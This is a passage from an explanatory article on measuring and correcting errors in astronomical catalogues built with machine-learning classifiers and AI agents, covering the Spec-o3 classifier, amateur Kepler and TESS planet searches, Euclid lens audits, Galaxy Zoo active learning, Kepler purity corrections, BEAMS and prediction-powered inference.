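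The model still makes too many errors to build a rare-object catalogue alone. On cataclysmic variables, it had an accuracy of 93.1% and an F1 score of 81%. If its errors were evenly split between missed objects and false acceptances, it found about 81% of the real objects and accepted about 4% of the lookalikes. In the LAMOST search described earlier, with 323 real objects among 170,000 candidates, those rates would leave about 7,400 candidates, of which some 260 would be real. At ten seconds per candidate, experts could inspect them in about 21 hours instead of 470, but they would never see the other 60 or so real objects.

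Spec-o3 cannot flag its doubtful verdicts, and Jia and colleagues list calibration, abstention and triage among the features it lacks. The training reward helps to explain this. A correct verdict receives 1 and a wrong one receives 0, so answering is always at least as good as declining. If "unsure" received 0.8, declining would give a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was below 80%, which is a form of Chow's rule.

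The written reasons might also help identify doubtful verdicts. Six astronomers rated 100 of Spec-o3's inspections for coherence and physical consistency, and four commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4) gave similar ratings. Jia and colleagues propose using such models to flag weak inspections for people to review. A coherent explanation can still support a wrong verdict, so a team would first have to check that inspections with low ratings are more often wrong.

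### Two amateur searches for planets

In November 2026, OpenAI's post *Searching for distant planets with Astra* described two amateur astronomers who used its AI tools on public data from Kepler and TESS. Unlike in the earlier tests, the models helped to build the search software as well as check its results. 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the details.

Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer, used the company's programming agent, Codex, to combine published search methods into one program and refine it through repeated tests. One agent in the program looked for dips in starlight, and another examined the best ones more closely. The program flagged more than 200 signals from about 100,000 Kepler stars, and ten of those signals came from confirmed planets.

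Bond singled out two of the new signals. One star, about half the Sun's diameter, dims every 13.8 days, as it would if a planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth were passing in front of it. The other dims every 4.8 days. An astronomer at the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, independently reran the search and found the same two signals.

The rerun makes a programming error or an invented result much less likely. It is weaker evidence that the candidates are planets, because an eclipsing pair of stars or a fault in the Kepler data would produce the same dips in both searches. The program found ten known planets, so it can detect real transits. To estimate its completeness, Bond would also need to know how many known planets it missed.

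Ethan Byrd, who founded an email software company, tried several models before choosing OpenAI's Astra for a search of about 19 million stars. Astra reviewed published methods, wrote the search software and made the first checks on the signals it found. The first round produced 49 candidates. Byrd has submitted the strongest to the TESS team for analysis and is preparing two more.

None of the new candidates from either search has been confirmed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026). To confirm one, astronomers would need to see the dips recur on schedule or measure the star's motion, which could take months or years.

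Astra is newer than the models tested above, so their accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. Better accuracy would not guarantee better measures of uncertainty. Reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.7's answers but made its grades uninformative. Both planet searches could be tested as Kepler's Robovetter was, on injected planets and scrambled light curves. Where a language model makes the checks, each test would cost more than a run of the Robovetter, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the model changed.

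## Measuring and correcting the errors that remain

The amateur planet searches produced lists of promising signals, but neither list shows how many planets the software missed. Every catalogue built by reviewing only selected cases has the same limitation. In the running example, people check the 10,940 objects the classifier accepted and find 950 real ones. Completeness would be 95% if the classifier had rejected 50 real objects and 16% if it had rejected 5,000, but the reviewers could not tell the difference because they see only the accepted objects.

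### Audit samples and injection tests

A team can look for missed objects in two ways. It can have people review an audit sample of cases drawn at random, whatever their score, or it can run an injection test, as the Kepler team did with simulated planets.

An audit uses real objects, including kinds nobody expected, but it finds very few of them. About one in 20,000 rejected objects in the running example is real, so reviewers would have to look at nearly 200,000 to find ten. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 1,650 hours.

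If a search recovers 850 of 1,000 simulated lenses in an injection test, its completeness for such lenses is 85%, give or take about two percentage points. But suppose one real lens in five is of a kind nobody simulated, and the search finds only 10% of those. Its true completeness is then 70%, but the injection test would still give about 85%, however many simulated lenses the team used.

The Euclid team used two sets of simulated lenses, one made from images of real galaxies and the other mostly computer-generated. Holloway and colleagues note that recovery depends on the brightness and width of the arc and on other properties, such as the difference in colour between the lens and the galaxy behind it. A simulated sample with the wrong mix of colours would therefore give a wrong estimate of completeness.

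### What an audit of 50,000 objects can show

Suppose a team reviews *n* randomly chosen rejects and finds nothing real. If a share *r* of all rejects is real, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. For 60 million rejects, the limits are as follows.

| Rejects reviewed, none real | Real objects that could remain | Review time at 30 seconds each |
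|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 8 hours |
| 50,000 | 3,600 | 420 hours |
| 500,000 | 360 | 4,200 hours |

The Euclid team carried out a mid-sized audit in which volunteers looked at 50,000 objects picked at random from the 68 million, regardless of the networks' scores. Seven were grade A or B lenses that the networks had already sent straight to the experts. That rate would imply about 8,400 such lenses in the main search area. The networks' direct route found 6,300, which is within the range expected by chance.

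The networks had rejected 49,876 of the 50,000. Among these, the audit turned up one grade B lens and no grade A lenses.

Each object in the audit represents about 1,200 in the main search. The team estimates that volunteers find only 24% of the grade A and B lenses that the networks have not already sent to experts, so the one lens found in the audit represents about 1,200 ÷ 0.24 = 5,000 missed lenses. This assumes that volunteers are as good at spotting lenses the networks rejected as those the networks passed on to them.

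The estimate for grade A lenses is even weaker. The audit found none, but the team's central estimate is that the networks missed 490. That number comes entirely from a standard adjustment, which adds half a lens to the number found to keep the estimate above zero. The likely range is zero to about 5,800, and its upper end exceeds the roughly 5,000 grade A lenses found in the whole main search. Holloway and colleagues therefore call the number of lenses beyond their threshold "extremely poorly known".

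Reviewers' false identifications can also ruin an audit of rare objects. If reviewers mistook one object in 10,000 for a lens, an audit of 50,000 objects would produce five false finds and imply 6,000 missing lenses that do not exist. Experts therefore need to check whatever volunteers find.

An audit also covers only the objects it samples from. The Euclid audit therefore cannot show how many lenses were lost in the initial cuts on brightness and compactness. The 2025 search had applied another cut, based on matches with the catalogue of Gaia, a satellite that maps stars. An audit of the objects that passed this cut could not have revealed that it was removing nearby lenses. A separate investigation found the problem, and the team dropped the cut in 2026.

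### Sampling more heavily where losses are likely

With stratified sampling, a team divides the rejects into bands by score and samples some bands more heavily, which can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Each missed object that reviewers find then counts as the number of objects in its band divided by the number reviewed there.

Suppose 60 million rejects contain 3,600 lenses, with 3,300 among the 600,000 highest-scoring rejects and 300 among the other 59.4 million. A simple random sample of 50,000 would contain about three lenses, giving an estimate of 3,600 with a standard error of about 2,100. If the team instead reviews 10,000 objects from the high-scoring group and 40,000 from the rest, it finds about 55 lenses in the high-scoring group, each representing 60 in the estimate, and the standard error falls to about 800. A simple random sample would need about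 335,000 reviews to reach the same standard error.

The gain depends on the scores being informative. The 40,000 reviews in the lower band would probably find no lenses, but the band could still contain up to about 4,400. Stratified sampling measures the near misses well, but it cannot rule out a large number of lenses that look nothing like those the classifier recognizes.

The Euclid team sampled by score from the objects that volunteers had rejected. After volunteer grading, experts checked 781 of the 14,315 rejects in the higher-scoring band, so each lens they found represented about 18 objects. This gave an estimate of 7,000 lost lenses, accurate to within about 800. At the first volunteer stage, experts checked only 140 of the 100,687 rejects in the lower band. They found ten lenses, each representing about 720 objects, which gave a similar estimate of 7,100 but a wider likely range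 of 3,900 to 11,700.

### When a classifier learns from its own selections

Retraining a classifier on the cases a team has reviewed can make it worse at finding the kinds of objects it already tends to miss. Suppose a survey contains 1,000 lenses with blue arcs and 1,000 with red arcs. The first network finds 800 of the blue and 400 of the red, and the team trains a second network on these 1,200.

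| | Lenses | Found by second network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blue, already known | 800 | 760 |
| Red, already known | 400 | 320 |
| Blue, missed before | 200 | 40 |
| Red, missed before | 600 | 30 |

The second network finds 90% of the known lenses used to test it. In the whole survey it finds 1,150 of 2,000 lenses, or 57.5%, slightly fewer than the first network. Two-thirds of its training examples had blue arcs, and the test set had the same imbalance, so the test could not reveal the lower rate across the survey.

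The Euclid team trained its networks partly on lenses that earlier versions had found. As described earlier, the team added simulated lenses to the training data and showed volunteers randomly chosen objects. It also gave different networks different training sets so that they would find a variety of lenses.

Of these safeguards, only the random objects could reveal a kind of lens nobody had thought of. They could also expose a very large failure, but one lens among 49,876 rejects is too few to show which kinds of lens the networks tend to miss.

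Active learning raises a similar problem, because the classifier helps to choose its own training examples. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) simulated active learning using old volunteer votes. They used Monte Carlo dropout to make repeated predictions for each galaxy, then requested labels for galaxies where each prediction was confident but the predictions disagreed. To reach a given accuracy, the network needed up to 60% fewer new labels for telling smooth galaxies from featured ones, and up to 35% fewer for recognising bars (straight bands of stars across a galaxy's centre). The advantage disappeared after about 3,000 labelled galaxies for the first task and about 6,000 for the second.

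The team then used the method to build a catalogue of 314,000 galaxies, described in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021). Collecting 40 volunteer answers for every galaxy would have taken about eight years, so from June 2019 the most informative galaxies received about 40 answers and the others about five. The system picked 6,939 galaxies, and a far larger share of these had visible features than of galaxies chosen at random. Estimating that share from the galaxies with many answers would therefore give too high a figure. The catalogue marks which galaxies the team chose at random, so that users can leave out the rest.

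The team was lukewarm about active learning. It was complex to set up, and nobody knew exactly how a galaxy's properties affected its chance of selection. It also wasn't guaranteed to improve the network, and the team had no clear measurement of whether it had. In a stratified audit, by contrast, a team sets each object's chance of selection and can correct for it.

### Counting objects without deciding each case

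A catalogue that lists only accepted objects hides how doubtful each one is. If it gives probabilities instead, a reader can estimate how many objects are real without deciding which ones. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities:

expected number = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The sum includes candidates that a threshold would discard, but it is only as accurate as the calibration. A hypothetical catalogue of 20,700 candidates illustrates this.

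| Published probability | Candidates | Sum of probabilities | True share real | Real objects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 0.25 | 125 |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 400 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Total | 20,700 | 780 | | 495 |

The sum is 58% too high. Most of the excess comes from the last group, where the published probability is wrong by only 0.01 but applies to 20,000 candidates. Treating the probabilities as correct would also give a standard error of only 23, which would make the count look precise.

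Walmsley, Smith and colleagues found an error of this kind in a published catalogue. They took 1,211 galaxies that experts had checked for bars and added up the bar probabilities from another team's neural network. They then did the same with two sets of recalibrated values.

| Source | Barred galaxies |
|---|---:|
| Experts' count | 379 |
| Published network probabilities | 559 |
| Volunteers' votes, recalibrated | 396 |
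| Votes predicted by the team's own network, recalibrated | 372 |

The published probabilities clustered around 0.4, where they were much too high. The team had fitted its recalibration curve to other galaxies from the experts' catalogue, but did not do the same for the published network. The comparison is therefore better evidence that recalibration helps than that the new network is better.

Vote fractions need recalibrating because they are not probabilities. If 30% of volunteers see a bar in each of 1,000 galaxies, all of those galaxies might have faint bars, or none might. The DECaLS team recommends using vote fractions as weights when comparing groups, such as the masses of disc and elliptical galaxies, but applying a cut when calculating the share of galaxies with bars. For strong bars, the team suggests selecting galaxies with a vote fraction above 0.8 and at least 20 votes, which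 favours purity over completeness.

Researchers can also use grades to estimate how many entries are real, once someone has measured the share of real entries in each grade. Suppose spectra of the Euclid systems that Lines and colleagues published showed that 95% of grade A entries, 70% of grade B and 20% of grade C were lenses. The catalogue would then contain about 13,900 lenses, including 1,800 from grade C. An error of ten percentage points in the grade B share would change the total by 900.

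### How purity changed the number of Earth-like planets

When a catalogue contains only accepted objects, users can still correct a count for purity and completeness. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) applied both corrections to the Kepler catalogue to estimate how many planets around stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler have a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's.

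| Correction | Planets per 100 stars | Likely range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness only | 3.4 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Completeness and purity | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 |

Correcting for purity more than halved the estimate. That is roughly what one would expect if about half the entries were noise, as Thompson and colleagues found for faint signals with long periods. Because both estimates use the same catalogue, the overlap between their ranges does not show that the difference is due to chance. Replacing the older measurements of the stars with newer ones also changed the result by a factor of about two, so purity was not the only large source of error.

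The team gave each candidate its own purity:

purity = (1 − chance of an astrophysical false positive) × share of similar signals that are not noise

"Similar" here means similar in strength and orbital period. If a candidate has a 10% chance of being a pair of eclipsing stars, and half the accepted signals in its range are noise, its purity is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues tested the correction in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) by changing the Robovetter's thresholds to make three more catalogues. One favoured completeness, one favoured purity, and one was designed to recover possible planets that the original had rejected. The true number of planets does not depend on the thresholds, so all four catalogues should give the same occurrence rate. The rates were statistically inconsistent without a purity correction, but they agreed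 after correction for both purity and completeness. Two different statistical methods gave the same result.

This is good evidence that the correction removes the effect of the thresholds, but weaker evidence that the corrected rate is right, because all four catalogues used the same inverted and scrambled data to measure noise. If those data contained too few false alarms of some kind, all four rates could be too high.

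The simpler approach of keeping only candidates with high Robovetter scores made the four catalogues more consistent, but not as consistent as a full purity correction did. It also discarded many probable planets with short periods and kept some candidates that were likely to be eclipsing stars. With the full correction in place, also filtering by score made no difference to the result, so Bryson and colleagues advise against it.

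The purity formula can give negative values when nearly all signals are noise. For the faint long-period signals described earlier, a measured false acceptance rate of 2.2% instead of 1.1% would have given a purity of about −1%. The 2020 study produced negative values with its most lenient catalogue, and avoided them by estimating the two rates together and requiring purity to lie between 0 and 1.

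### Supernovae of uncertain type

Some studies use a catalogue to measure something other than a count. Type Ia supernovae all reach nearly the same true brightness, so astronomers can calculate their distances from their apparent brightness and use those distances to trace the expansion of the universe. Other types are usually fainter. Astronomers can tell the types apart by their spectra, but surveys find far too many supernovae to take a spectrum of each one.

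One option is to keep only supernovae with a high probability of being Type Ia. Knights, Bassett and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the Future of Supernova Cosmology*, showed that the supernovae of other types that remain can bias the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 selected supernovae are of other types and look one magnitude (a logarithmic unit of brightness) too faint. The average is then 0.05 magnitudes too faint, which makes the estimated distance 2.3% too large. If Type Ia supernovae vary by 0.15 magnitudes, this bias is about ten times the random error of the average. A larger sample would reduce only the random error.

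Kunz and colleagues proposed another method in 2007, in *Bayesian Estimation Applied to Multiple Species*, known as BEAMS. It keeps every supernova and allows for both possibilities:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π [*P*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ(Ia) + (1 − *P*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ(other)]

θ stands for the properties of the universe that the study measures, and *P*ᵢ is the probability that supernova *i* is Type Ia. The two *L* terms give how likely its measured distance would be if it were Type Ia and if it were another type. Π multiplies the bracketed terms for all the supernovae together.

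A supernova's brightness helps to determine its type. Suppose other types are on average one magnitude fainter than Type Ia, with a spread of 0.5. A supernova with *P* = 0.9 that is 0.6 magnitudes fainter than predicted for Type Ia would have a 1.4% chance of being Type Ia, so it would hardly affect the result. If its brightness matched the prediction, the chance would be above 99%.

A supernova of uncertain type adds information roughly in proportion to its probability of being Type Ia. A thousand with an average probability of 0.5 provide about as much information as 500 known Type Ia supernovae, or slightly less if the two populations are hard to separate. In a test for Rubin's current survey, *Cosmology with Photometric Surveys of Type Ia Supernovae* (2009) added 250 lookalikes to 1,000 Type Ia supernovae. Treating the whole sample as Type Ia gave a completely wrong result for how dark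 energy changes over time, and a Bayesian method of this kind improved it significantly.

BEAMS depends mainly on a good description of the supernovae that are not Type Ia. If the model gives them the wrong brightness or too narrow a spread, some will affect the result as if they were Type Ia. The probabilities also need to be calibrated, although *Characterizing the contaminating distance distribution for Bayesian supernova cosmology* (2010) describes a version that handles unknown or uncertain probabilities by estimating a single overall probability from the data. The formula also treats the supernovae as independent, but Knights and colleagues extended the method to correlated measurements.

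### Correcting a count with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither calibrated scores nor a model of the contaminants. It uses a random sample of labelled cases to measure the average error of the scores, then subtracts that error from the total:

count = sum of all scores + number of candidates × average of (label − score) in the sample

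A label is 1 for a real object and 0 for any other. In the invented catalogue of 20,700 candidates, the scores add up to 780. A random sample of 2,000 candidates would on average contain 47.8 real objects and have scores adding up to 75.4. The average difference between label and score is then −0.0138 per candidate, which gives a correction of −285 for the whole catalogue. The corrected count is 495, which is the true number.

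The estimate would vary somewhat from sample to sample, with a standard error of about 58. Using the 2,000 labels without the scores would raise the standard error to about 71, and the team would need nearly 3,000 labels to match the combined method. The gain is modest because the scores are poor at predicting which of the 20,000 low-scoring candidates are real. Better scores would reduce the error further, and even bad scores would not bias the estimate, though they would make it less precise.

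The method's main assumptions are that the labelled cases are a random sample of the candidates and that their labels are correct. Cases that a classifier sent for review because they looked promising or doubtful are not a random sample. If experts supply the labels, the method estimates how many candidates experts would accept, so the estimate includes any mistakes they all make.

For very rare objects, even a large random sample may contain too few real ones to measure the correction. A team can then label more of the high-scoring candidates and weight each label by 1 divided by that candidate's chance of selection. This works only if the team recorded those chances when it drew the sample and gave every candidate, even the lowest-scoring, some chance of selection.
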